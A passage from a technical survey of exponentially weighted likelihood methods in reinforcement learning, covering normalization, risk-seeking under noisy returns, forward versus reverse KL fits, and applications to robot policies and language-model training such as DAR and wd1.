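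Ten samples would be too few to estimate Z even if they came from the reference policy. In the three-response example with β = 0.2, almost all of Z comes from the best response, which the reference gives 20% of the time. Ten samples miss that response in about 11% of cases, and the estimate is then at most 4.5 when the true value is 134. Dividing by that estimate would give the state at least 30 times too much weight.

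Nair and colleagues also argue that the omission is probably harmless because it affects only the relative weight of states. The state distribution in the data already differs from the new policy's, so preserving it exactly has limited value. *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same argument and adds that one can minimize the KL divergence under any state distribution that covers the same states. This holds if the policy can fit the target exactly in every state, but otherwise the weights affect which states it fits poorly.

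A learner that can sample several actions per state does not have to estimate Z(s) separately. MPO and FERPO divide each weight by the sum of the weights for all actions sampled in the same state. This normalization is still approximate with few samples. On one simulated walking task, raising the number of samples from 8 to 16 increased FERPO's average return from 34.3 to 34.8. Sanokowski and colleagues did not compare normalized and unnormalized weights, and say their analysis does not establish which performs better.

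Logged data often has only one action per state, so some methods normalize over a whole minibatch instead. This rescales every state in the minibatch equally, so it does not restore Z(s). *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the resulting estimator is biased and noisier than sampling from the target distribution. It proposes drawing examples from the log with probabilities proportional to exp(A/β) and training on them unweighted. The factor Z(s) is still present, since states with larger weights are drawn more often.

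*AWLS* (2026), a method for steering robot policies, rescales the advantages in each minibatch to lie between 0 and 1 before exponentiating them. With a fixed temperature and no rescaling, large advantages can concentrate nearly all the weight on one example or produce weights too large for 32-bit floating point. At β = 0.05, this overflow happens for advantages above about 4.4. Rescaling limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, but it also stretches trivial differences to the full range when all the actions in a minibatch are about equally good.

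*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) avoids the normalizer by comparing two actions in the same state, because Z(s) cancels in the difference between the actions' log-ratios.

### Two arms and a lucky return

The baseline and the normalizer affect how much weight each state gets. Noise in the returns changes the ranking of actions within a state, which is why RWR can favor a risky action over a better safe one. Wang, Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice between two arms. Arm one gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and makes up two thirds of the data. Arm two always gives 0.9 and makes up the other third. The reference policy has an average reward of about 0.63, and the best policy always chooses arm two.

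A learner that knows the expected payoffs exponentiates 0.5 and 0.9. With β = 0.2, the weights are e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 and e^4.5 ≈ 90.0. Multiplying by the shares of the data gives 8.1 and 30.0, so arm two gets 79%. A learner that exponentiates each sampled payoff gives arm one a weight of 1 when it pays nothing and e^5 ≈ 148 when it pays 1. Arm one's average weight is then 74.7, or 49.8 after multiplying by its share of the data. The figure for arm two is still 30.0, so it gets only 38%.

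| β | Arm two, expected payoffs | Arm two, sampled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 43% | 40% |
| 0.46 | 54% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 12% |

With sampled payoffs, the new policy gives arm two a lower probability than arm one at every temperature β. The ratio of arm two's probability to arm one's is e^(0.9/β) / (1 + e^(1/β)), which is always less than 1. When β is below about 0.14, the new policy earns less than the reference. Subtracting a baseline cannot help, because it divides all the weights by the same number.

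The weighting fails at every temperature only because arm one has twice as much data. With equal data, it would favor arm two for any β above about 0.14. AWR's cap on the weights also changes the result. At β = 0.05, payoffs of 0.9 and 1 both reach the cap of 20, while a payoff of 0 gets a weight near zero. Arm one's average weight is then about 10, half of arm two's, but it has twice as much data, so each arm gets about 50%.

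### Why noise makes the policy seek risk

With sampled returns, the fitted probability of an action is proportional to μ(a|s) times the average of exp(R/β), where R is the return after that action. This equals the tilted policy with Q(s,a) replaced by

C(s,a) = β log E[exp(R/β)].

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so C(s,a) ≥ Q(s,a), with equality only if the return is certain. For large β, C is approximately Q + Var(R)/(2β), which is exact for normally distributed returns. In the example with β = 0.2, arm one has an average return of 0.5 but is weighted as if its return were always 0.86.

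C(s,a) is a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that a gambler would consider as good as the bet. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) uses the same formula with a risk parameter whose sign determines whether the learner avoids or seeks variance. Exponentiating R/β corresponds to the risk-seeking sign, and a lower β makes the learner more risk-seeking.

Risk-seeking can be useful when the randomness comes from the reference policy's own later choices. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) notes that it may help in deterministic environments, where an agent can exactly repeat a successful run, but that it does not generally guarantee a higher expected return. In the earlier two-door problem, the logged returns are 9 and −11 for continuing and 0 for stopping. With β = 1, exponentiating these returns makes the agent continue almost every time, which is right because the new policy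 will take the good door.

If the doors are replaced with a coin toss that the agent cannot influence, the log contains the same returns and the agent again continues almost every time, but its expected return is now −1, while stopping would earn 0. AWR's good results come mostly from simulated physics, where the same action in the same state usually has the same effect, so they are weak evidence about settings where randomness comes from the environment.

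Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a single observed return gives a biased estimate of the exponentiated advantage, but report that using one worked well in their experiments. They attribute the bias to the mixture of policies in the buffer, but random rewards or transitions cause it even when a single policy generated all the data. AWR's TD(λ) estimates reduce the noise in the returns but do not remove it.

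Noise in the returns also makes the weighted data less informative. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) notes that gradient estimates proportional to exponentiated returns have high variance and can be numerically unstable. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, then for large N, N weighted examples are only as informative as N·exp(−σ²/β²) equally weighted ones. That is 37% of N when σ = β and 1.8% when σ = 2β. A state with noisier returns also has a larger Z(s), so it counts more in the loss even if all its actions are equally good.

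### What a learned critic fixes and what it adds

A critic averages an action's outcomes before the exponential is applied, as in MPO. With enough data, its estimates for the two arms approach 0.5 and 0.9, and the learner recovers the 79% for arm two. Wang, Novikov and colleagues give this as their main argument for using a critic in CRR.

"Critic Regularized Regression" (CRR) also tests advantages based on five steps of observed rewards, and performance fell. The paper attributes the drop to old data, because the recorded rewards reflect the choices of policies unlike the current one. The test used the strict binary filter rather than exponential weights, so it does not measure how much harm risk-seeking does.

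The exponential also magnifies the critic's errors. Overestimating an action's value by e multiplies its weight by exp(e/β), so at β = 0.3 an error of 1 raises the weight 28-fold. In the two-arm problem with β = 0.2, a critic that overrates arm one by more than about 0.26 makes it the preferred arm again. Noise in observed returns predictably favors actions with variable outcomes, whereas critic errors can favor any action.

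Some of these errors come from the offline problem described earlier, in which the critic's training target relies on next actions that are not in the log. Training the policy only on logged actions makes such actions less likely. Observed returns avoid the problem because they do not use Q-values. For the manipulation tasks, where rewards are never positive, Nair and colleagues also clamped Q at a maximum of zero, which stabilized training slightly.

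## Fitting the tilted policy with a trainable model

Even with exact advantages, one source of error is left, because the agent acts with a network trained to approximate the tilted policy. When the network cannot match that policy, the training objective determines which differences remain.

### Two projections

The KL divergence between π* and π_θ can be taken in either order. The forward-KL projection minimizes KL(π*‖π_θ) over θ. Only the term −Σ_a π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s) depends on θ, so this is equivalent to maximizing the weighted log-likelihood derived earlier, with weights exp(A/β)/Z(s) on the reference policy's actions.

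The reverse-KL projection minimizes KL(π_θ‖π*) instead. Rearranging the identity that proved π* optimal gives

β KL(π_θ‖π*) = β KL(π_θ‖μ) − Σ_a π_θ(a|s) A(s,a) + β log Z(s).

Because the last term does not depend on θ, minimizing the left-hand side, averaged over states, is the same as maximizing the average advantage minus β KL(π_θ‖μ). The reverse projection is thus the original KL-regularized problem, restricted to policies that the model can represent. The normalizer only adds a constant here, so it can be omitted, whereas in the forward projection it multiplies each state's loss.

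The policy π_θ therefore falls short of the optimal penalized objective by β KL(π_θ‖π*), whereas weighted likelihood minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖π_θ). If the model can represent π*, both divergences are minimized by π*. Otherwise their minimizers generally differ, and weighted likelihood doesn't find the model's best policy for the penalized objective from which the weights were derived.

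The one-parameter model from the previous section, with rewards of 10 and 14 for the second prompt, illustrates this. With β = 1, the tilted policy chooses response A 73% of the time for one prompt and 2% for the other. The forward projection averages these probabilities, which gives the 37% found earlier. The reverse projection averages their log-odds and gives 18%. After subtracting the KL penalty, the forward fit gains 0.16 per prompt over the reference and the reverse fit gains 0.26. (Advantage weights without the normalizer also gave 18%, but they agree with the reverse projection only in special cases like this one, with two prompts and two equally likely responses each.)

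### Why methods use the forward projection anyway

Nair and colleagues note that AWAC could have used either KL direction. The reverse objective contains log μ(a|s) for actions that the new policy proposes, so the learner needs the reference's probabilities. With logged data, it usually has to estimate them with a separate model, which limited BEAR during online practice. The forward projection needs only samples from the reference.

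The reverse projection also evaluates the advantage at the new policy's own actions, where a critic trained on a fixed log is least reliable. Weighted likelihood uses the advantage only at logged actions.

Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) note in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* that if a policy applies a softmax to one free parameter per action, the forward KL is convex in those parameters, while the reverse KL generally is not.

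The argument about probabilities does not apply when the reference is a network whose probabilities the learner can compute, such as the current policy in MPO or a pretrained language model.

### A target with two peaks

Suppose an action is a single number, and the reference policy is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward is 1 within 0.2 of +1 and −1 everywhere else, so the reference policy's average reward is 0. With β = 1, the tilted policy puts 88% of its probability near +1, and its average reward is about 0.76.

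If the parametric policy is a single Gaussian, weighted likelihood gives it the tilted policy's mean, 0.76, and standard deviation, 0.65. Only 23% of its probability lies within 0.2 of +1, and its average reward is about −0.55, which is worse than the reference's. Many of its actions fall between the two peaks, where the reference almost never acts. Its divergence KL(π_θ‖μ) is about 63, compared with 0.33 for the tilted policy, so the fit does not preserve the KL limit that the tilted policy satisfies.

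The reverse projection would fit only one peak. A Gaussian that matches the peak at +1 earns 1 and has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the reference, so its penalized value is 0.31, compared with 0.43 for π*. The peak at −1 is a local optimum with a penalized value of −1.69, and gradient-based training that starts there may never leave it.

No single Gaussian has a divergence much below 0.69 from this reference, so none satisfies the limit of 0.33 that corresponds to β = 1. When the model can represent only some policies, a KL limit and a KL penalty are no longer interchangeable.

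Lowering the temperature helps in this example:

| β | Reward of π* (also the fitted mean) | Fitted standard deviation | Reward of the fitted Gaussian | Reward of always taking its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.89 | −0.70 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | −0.55 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1 |

Weighting improves on plain cloning (β = ∞) at every temperature, but the fitted policy beats the reference only when the tilted policy has almost no probability mass left in the peak at −1.

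### More flexible policies and less sensitive losses

A mixture of two Gaussians could represent the tilted policy in this example exactly, and the forward projection would then earn 0.76. But a flexible policy may not be enough. *LAPO* (Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can pass an obstacle on the left for a reward of 1 or on the right for a reward of 10, and hits the obstacle if it goes straight. Most of the demonstrations go left. AWAC with a Gaussian policy earns 2.43 on average because many of its actions hit the obstacle. AWAC with a Gaussian mixture avoids the obstacle but earns only 4.39, which corresponds to going right 38% of the time. The remaining loss probably comes from the target, since mildly tilting a reference that mostly goes left produces a policy that still often goes left.

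LAPO (latent-variable advantage-weighted policy optimization) uses two networks. A decoder turns a state and a random code into an action, and it learns by weighted likelihood, so typical codes produce actions similar to the high-advantage data. A small policy then chooses the code that maximizes Q from a fixed range, which discourages the decoder from producing unfamiliar actions. In the obstacle example, the decoder with random codes earns 4.24, and the policy over codes earns the full 10. PLAS, which uses the same arrangement with an unweighted decoder, earns about 1 because its decoder reproduces only the common actions. On simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues report an average improvement over the next best method of 49% with data from mixed sources and 8% with narrower data sets.

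Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, keeps the simple policy and changes the loss. For a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, weighted likelihood is weighted squared error, so each example pulls on the fitted mean in proportion to its distance. Suppose a share p of the logged actions are poor, and let m⁺ be the mean that the good actions alone would give. Hu proves that the fitted mean m satisfies

|m − m⁺| ≤ p · E_poor[w |a − m⁺|] / E[w],

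where E_poor averages over the poor actions, E over all of them, and w is the exponential weight. In the two-peak example with β = 1, the bound is exact. It gives 0.5 × 0.37 × 2 / 1.54 ≈ 0.24, the distance from 0.76 to 1.

A loss whose gradient does not grow with distance fixes this. With absolute error, the fit is a weighted median, which is close to +1 in the two-peak example because 88% of the weight is there. Hu also proposes a "flat" loss whose gradient fades to zero for distant actions.

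Hu compared these losses on a simulated hopping robot, using the same pretrained advantages for each. Squared error scored 59.1, absolute error 61.3 and the flat loss 76.2, on a scale where 100 is near-expert.

CAWR also samples high-advantage examples more often during training. If the sampling probabilities are proportional to exp(A/β) and the loss applies the same weights again, the policy is tilted twice, which is equivalent to halving the temperature. Tuning β alone may therefore provide some of the gain from this sampling. Hu reports that the sampling improves results with every loss, but with the flat loss, three of the six sampling rules scored below 76.2, and the worst scored 30.1.

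The full method used absolute error with prioritized sampling. On a HalfCheetah data set that mixes medium and expert behavior, it scored 93.3, while Hu's reproduction of IQL scored 62.6. The original IQL paper reported 86.7 on that data set, so Hu's baseline may be too weak. Like CRR's, the scores are the best reached during training.

### Leftover noise and missing actions

A policy fitted by weighted likelihood keeps some of the randomness in its data, which helps exploration but lowers reward when the agent is supposed to perform well. A simple remedy is to turn the noise off, as Wang, Novikov and colleagues did when they evaluated CRR's policies.

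The last column of the two-peak table shows when removing the noise works. At β = 0.5, always taking the mean action raises the reward from 0.07 to 1, because the mean is inside the rewarded range. At β = 1, the mean of 0.76 is just outside that range, and always taking it lowers the reward from −0.55 to −1. Removing the noise helps when the mean is a good action, but averaging several good actions may not give a good action.

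Weighted likelihood also cannot learn an action that the reference never takes. Wang, Novikov and colleagues prove that CRR selects only actions in the data when states and actions are finite. This makes CRR safe, but no temperature will recover a good action missing from the log. A Gaussian policy can sample actions outside the data, as the two-peak example shows, but without regard to their value. Its mean is a weighted average of logged actions, so the mean cannot move beyond the most extreme of them.

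Learners that collect new data are less restricted. In MPO, the current policy's noise produces actions that the previous policy rarely took, and the next round can give the good ones more weight. With a fixed log, the alternative is to use the critic to choose unfamiliar actions, which exposes the policy to the critic's errors.

### Too few effective examples

Low temperatures bring the tilted policy closer to the best action but concentrate the weight on fewer examples. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, note that an example with weight e¹⁰ dominates one with weight e², since it counts about 3,000 times as much. As with noisy returns, the effective number of examples can then be a small fraction of the total.

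On a maze-navigation task with 100,000 logged transitions, Park and colleagues found that AWR overfitted severely at a temperature of 1/3. Its loss on held-out data became much worse than its loss on the training data.

Capping the weights and raising the temperature both spread the weight more evenly, but they also weaken the preference for good actions. MPO instead limits the fitting step. If one of the actions sampled in a state carries nearly all the weight, maximum likelihood would move the Gaussian's mean to that action and shrink its standard deviation almost to zero, which would end exploration. MPO prevents this with separate KL limits on the mean and the covariance. For a one-dimensional action, the limits used on the standard control tasks allow the mean to move by about 0.45 standard deviations per update and the standard deviation to change by about 1%. The policy can still change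 over many updates if the weights keep favoring similar actions, but a single highly weighted sample has little effect.

### One action per state

The weights may have no effect on the fitted policy when each state appears in the log only once, as is usual with camera images or continuous measurements. The objective is then a sum of terms w_i log π_θ(a_i|s_i), one per state. A model flexible enough to fit each state independently can maximize every term, and multiplying a term by a positive weight does not change where its maximum occurs. The best fit therefore reproduces every logged action, good or bad, as plain cloning would.

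In the first example of weighted likelihood, the log held two correct and eight wrong responses to one prompt, and the weights raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 60%. If the ten responses belong to ten different prompts, a model that memorizes them answers only two of the prompts correctly, whatever the weights.

This is consistent with the derivation. If each state has only one logged action, the reference policy in the data always takes that action, and tilting leaves it unchanged because dividing by Z(s) cancels the weight. The weights matter only to the extent that the model generalizes between states. If two similar states have different logged actions and the model cannot fit both, it fits the one with the larger weight more closely.

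Park and colleagues raise this as a theoretical problem for AWR. Related experiments with image classifiers and other networks suggest it can happen in practice. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained networks with weight ratios between classes from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough training the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. L2 regularization restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

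Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this loss of influence formally by analyzing which of the many solutions that fit the data gradient descent tends toward. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached consistent results on toy data and a standard set of small images. These experiments involve classification, and the weights may retain more influence on policies trained for a short time or with few parameters.

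There are several ways around the problem:

- MPO compares several actions in each state, so the weights directly change the fitted distribution.
- CRR's binary filter gives bad actions a weight of exactly zero. The model then no longer has to fit them, and its behavior in those states depends on what it learned elsewhere.
- Early stopping and L2 regularization keep the model from memorizing the log, though the effective strength of the weights then depends on training choices that have nothing to do with β.
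- Regression on the log-ratio gives each example its own target, so a single bad action can lose probability without a better one in the same state.

### Forward and reverse KL in experiments

Chan and colleagues compared the two projections using a uniform reference, which avoids the problem of an unknown one. The tilted policy, their target, is then proportional to exp(Q/β). The corresponding objective, the soft return, adds β times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward at every step. Adding β log μ(a|s) to the reward as well turns this into the KL-regularized problem for any reference μ that gives every action some probability.

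They prove that the soft return improves if and only if the reverse KL to the target falls on average over the states that the new policy visits. The gain is β/(1 − γ) times the average reduction over those states. Any such reduction therefore improves the soft return, even if the model cannot represent the target.

Reducing the forward KL carries no such guarantee. Suppose the target takes a good action 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. An old policy that takes the bad action once in ten billion tries has a forward KL of 1.98, because it almost never takes an action that the target takes 10% of the time. A new policy that takes the bad action 90% of the time is much worse, yet its forward KL is lower, at 1.76. The reverse KL rises from 0.11 to 1.76. Chan and colleagues prove that a large enough reduction in the forward KL does guarantee improvement, but when they checked their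 condition on problems with five actions, it often required nearly the largest possible reduction.

The experimental results are more mixed. In a problem with two reward peaks of different heights and a Gaussian policy, the reverse KL had two local minima and the forward KL had one, so training with the forward KL was more likely to reach its optimum. But as the temperature rose, that optimum moved toward the middle faster than the reverse KL's optimum did.

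Chan and colleagues found the same trade-off in a task with two states, where they trained 1,000 policies from different starting points at each temperature. The reverse KL generally led to better policies, although without entropy regularization some runs got stuck at poor ones. When they estimated the gradients from ten sampled actions instead of computing them almost exactly, the reverse-KL results became much more variable, while the forward-KL results hardly changed. The forward KL also produced noisier policies at every temperature. This helped it explore more in a maze with a reward of 1,000 at a nearby exit and 100,000 at a distant one.

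On standard benchmarks, Chan and colleagues found almost no difference for discrete actions and very little for continuous ones. They suggest that the targets in these tasks mostly have a single peak, which a Gaussian can represent. If so, these benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks where several distinct actions are good.

### Weighted likelihood and direct maximization

Park and colleagues tested how much of a critic's knowledge reaches the policy. They trained the critic first, and then extracted policies from the same critic in three ways:

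- AWR, with weights exp(A/β).
- DDPG+BC, which adjusts the policy's mean action to increase Q directly and adds a cloning term, α log π_θ(a|s), for logged actions.
- Best-of-N sampling, which draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q.

DDPG+BC does not need the reference's probabilities either. Averaged over the data, its cloning term equals −α KL(μ‖π_θ) plus a constant, so it penalizes KL with the arguments in the opposite order from the original problem. But it relies on the critic's gradient at actions that may not be in the data.

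The study covers eight simulated environments with two ways of training the critic, or 16 settings, and a total of 15,488 runs. Park and colleagues tuned the temperature or its equivalent separately for each method and amount of data. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Critic training | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
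| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Maze with varying goals | Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen manipulation | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Maze with one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Manipulation from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gap between AWR and DDPG+BC was largest on exploratory data, which cover a wide range and contain many poor actions. On the walker task, AWR's actions were less spread out than DDPG+BC's and stayed closer to the center of the action range. AWR did not score well there even at a temperature of 0.01. On the maze with varying goals, AWR's performance depended mainly on how much data the policy was trained on, whatever the temperature, while DDPG+BC at a suitable setting also benefited from a better critic.

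Park and colleagues advise against ever using weighted cloning. That seems too strong, since AWR did better on one task and about as well on a few others, and all the tasks were simulated. Direct maximization is also more vulnerable to critic errors on actions outside the logged data. Still, the results show that weighted likelihood can fail to use much of what a good critic has learned, especially when the data are varied and mostly poor.

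They also looked for errors at states outside the data, where neither projection constrains the policy. They trained IQL agents offline on six tasks, let them continue learning online, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, online training barely changed the error on training states or on held-out states from the same dataset, and reduced it only on states the agent itself visited. The error on those visited states best predicted performance.

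One remedy is to collect data that cover more states, even if the actions are worse. Another is to adjust each action at run time by a small step in the direction that increases Q. This needs one extra line of code and no retraining, and it improved scores on many tasks.

### Does the weighted loss solve the constrained problem?

Papers on weighted likelihood sometimes claim that it reaches the optimum of the KL-constrained problem. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem about its method for training vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The proof derives the tilted policy correctly. It then asserts that the maximum-likelihood solution for π_θ is proportional to π_ref exp(Q/β), where π_ref is the reference policy, and concludes that the loss "implements the optimal constraint policy improvement".

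The assertion holds only if π_θ can be any distribution and the average over the reference is exact. The two-peak example meets every other condition, with a single state, exact advantages and no cap on the weights. Its weighted-likelihood optimum has a penalized value of about −63, while the best Gaussian reaches 0.31. The theorem is correct for an unrestricted policy, but it does not show that a trained network solves the constrained problem.

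ALOE's policy, a flow model with about 3 billion parameters, is much more flexible than a Gaussian and can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. Its training differs from the theorem in two further ways, neither of which is a serious problem in principle. First, ALOE clips A/β to a fixed range before exponentiating, which gives the tilted policy for the clipped advantages. Second, it replaces the log-likelihood, which takes too much computation for a flow model, with a weighted squared error on the flow's predictions. With enough data and flexibility, minimizing this error yields a model that samples from the same tilted policy, because weighting the examples is equivalent to drawing them from that policy.

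The exact average over the reference is harder to justify. Each of ALOE's training examples pairs a set of camera images with a sequence of 50 actions, so a state almost never recurs. The weights would not affect a model that fitted every example perfectly. They can still matter in ALOE because the policy gets only 5,000 gradient steps per round and must generalize across similar images.

Yang and colleagues tested the policies on real robots, with 60 trials per task. DAgger clones the successful data without weighting it. Their AWR baseline uses the same weighted training as ALOE but estimates advantages from observed returns.

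| Task | DAgger | AWR | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 43% | 65% | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 43% | 52% | 59% |
| Sorting products | 82% | 80% | 87% |
| Assembling a phone package | 55% | 80% | 95% |

The comparison on the last task also included RECAP, which uses the same critic design as AWR but extracts the policy differently. It labels each action as good or bad, trains the policy with the label as an input, and gives it the "good" label when the robot acts. RECAP succeeded in 70% of trials and AWR in 80%. With 60 trials each, the standard errors are between five and six percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

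Removing the clipping from ALOE's weights lowered success rates by two to five points, which is also within the noise, but made the policy's training loss vary about eight times as much. Yang and colleagues attribute most of ALOE's gain to its critic, but they did not test maximizing that critic directly, so their results do not show whether a different extraction method would have used it better.

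## Language models trained by exponentially weighted likelihood

### The prompt as the state

Language models can learn from the same weighted loss as robots. With a prompt x as the state, a whole response y as the action and a grader's score r(x,y) as the reward, the tilted policy is

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Part of the derivation becomes exact when a language model gives a single response to each prompt. The prompts come from a fixed collection, so changing the policy doesn't change them, and the derivation doesn't have to approximate the new policy's state visits with the old policy's. With only one decision, it also doesn't matter which policy's advantage goes into the exponent, which avoids the mismatch that can make AWAC or CRR worse from one round to the next. If the grader always gives the same response the same score, the bias toward risky actions disappears too.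 These benefits are lost in a conversation with several turns, because the model's first message affects what the user writes next.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, so computing Z(x) is infeasible. A learner typically sees only four or eight responses per prompt. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains a correct solution less than 8% of the time. When a group contains no correct solution, no temperature can favor one. Every token in a response also gets the same weight, so training on a correct solution with a pointless detour makes the detour more likely too.

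### Two references at once

A language model trained in rounds has two natural reference policies. One is the model it started from, which guards against overfitting the grader. The other is the current policy, which wrote the latest responses. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, penalize distance from both. Let μ₀ be the starting model, π_k the policy after k rounds, and β₀ and β₁ the prices of moving away from each. The objective for one prompt is

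Σ_y π(y|x) A(x,y) − β₀ KL(π‖μ₀) − β₁ KL(π‖π_k).

Let β = β₀ + β₁ and κ = β₀/β. The two penalties then add up to β times the average of log π − κ log μ₀ − (1 − κ) log π_k. Apart from a constant, this is a single KL penalty toward a geometric mixture of the two references, so the earlier solution applies:

π*(y|x) = μ₀(y|x)^κ π_k(y|x)^(1−κ) exp(A(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The training responses come from π_k and not from the mixture, and the weight has to correct for this:

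w(x,y) = (μ₀(y|x)/π_k(y|x))^κ exp(A(x,y)/β).

The first factor, the anchor, reduces the weight of a response that training has already made more likely than it was under μ₀.

With exact fits and fixed rewards, the coefficient β₀ determines where the policy ends up over many rounds, and β₁ affects only how fast it gets there. After k rounds, the policy is μ₀ tilted at a temperature of β₀/(1 − (1 − κ)^k), which falls from β toward β₀. In the three-response example with both coefficients at 0.5, the first round gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and later rounds approach (0.04, 0.16, 0.80). Without β₀, the policy would converge to always giving the best response.

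Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) samples four responses per prompt, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the advantages in the batch. It caps the product of its two weighting factors at 20. The main experiments use β = 0.05 and κ = 0.1. At this β, the exponential factor reaches 20 for a response 0.15 standard deviations above the average and falls below 0.05 for one the same distance below. DAR therefore behaves much like CRR's binary filter, copying above-average responses and nearly ignoring the rest.

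The cap also weakens the anchor. A response one standard deviation above the average has an exponential factor of e^20, so the anchor reduces its capped weight only after training has multiplied the response's probability by more than e^170.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with scores from the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's responses with those of the reference model. These are results for the best checkpoint of each method, averaged over three seeds:

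| Method | Summaries, win rate | Summaries, characters | Helpfulness, win rate | Harmlessness, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 66% | 146 | 73% | 82% |
| RLOO | 80% | 162 | 88% | 85% |
| Best of four | 98% | 409 | 88% | 84% |
| DAR | 98% | 250 | 93% | 86% |

RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline. "Best of four" trains only on the highest-scoring response in each group. Best of four matched DAR on summaries, but its summaries were 64% longer, which suggests that it overfitted to the grader more. He et al. had trouble tuning PPO, so PPO's low scores are weak evidence about the method.

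A second experiment started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scores 8.40 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The paper's table gives scores of 8.526 for DAR and 8.502 for RLOO, but its text gives 8.572 for DAR. With either figure, DAR's lead is smaller than the variation the paper reports for RLOO.

### Weights within a group

Several methods sample n responses to each prompt and, like MPO, normalize the weights within the group:

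w_i = exp(A_i/β) / Σ_j exp(A_j/β).

This group softmax estimates Z(x) from the same few samples, which limits how far one round can move the policy. A response with probability p under μ appears np times in a group on average, and each copy gets a weight of at most 1. Its fitted probability, averaged over many groups, is therefore at most np. One round can multiply a probability by at most n, however low the temperature, so the KL divergence from μ cannot exceed log n, which is about 1.4 for groups of four and 2.1 for groups of eight.

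The limit reduces the damage from grading errors. In the earlier example, a faulty grader overrates a one-in-a-million response by 20β, and the exact tilted policy gives that response a probability of 99.8%. With groups of eight, the fitted policy gives it at most eight in a million. The limit also holds back good responses that the grader rates correctly. If the best response starts with a probability of 20%, groups of four miss it 41% of the time, so the fitted policy gives it only 59% even at zero temperature.

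Each group also needs at least two responses with different rewards. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so with one response per prompt the method reduces to plain cloning. Without the softmax, a single response can still get a high or low weight, but as with logged robot data, the weight matters only if the model generalizes between prompts.

One response per prompt may often be enough. He and colleagues found that DAR worked nearly as well with one as with several. Their model generates new responses in every round and is trained for only four gradient steps on each batch, so it has little opportunity to memorize. However, Qwen2-72B-Instruct both supplied the training rewards and judged this comparison, so a response that exploited the grader would have counted as a success.

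*wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) applies group weights to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over many steps. The probability of a complete response is hard to compute for these models, so training relies on approximations. Approximation errors are a problem for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method for language models, because it multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. If the two approximate log-probabilities are each off by 0.5 in opposite directions, the ratio is wrong by a factor of e. Weighted likelihood uses only log π_θ, so the error enters the loss without being exponentiated.

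The derivation in *wd1* has the same two KL penalties as DAR, but the experiments set the price for leaving the starting model to zero. The reference is then the current policy. The loss that follows from this derivation did not work. The table shows test accuracy on two number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, with responses of up to 256 tokens:

| Training of LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
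|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 19.5% | 76.7% | 32.4% |
| Exponential weights | 6.7% | 13.7% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Exponential weights with a penalty (wd1) | 25.2% | 51.2% | 80.8% | 34.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 27.0% | 80.7% | 34.4% |

Tang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that bad responses get weights close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from them. The second is that the weights are always positive, so a group of equally bad responses gets equal positive weights, and training makes all of them more likely. In the exact derivation, equal weights are harmless because fitting all of μ's responses equally reproduces μ. But with only a few samples, training moves the model toward whichever wrong answers it happened to write.

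To fix this, they compute a second set of weights, proportional to exp(−A/β), and subtract it from the first. If all the responses in a group have the same reward, the two sets cancel, though only approximately in practice because the implementation normalizes over all the groups in a batch. With this penalty, accuracy on Sudoku rose further, to 76.4%, after 12,500 training steps. An extended version that also trains on the model's intermediate drafts reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 after only 20 steps.

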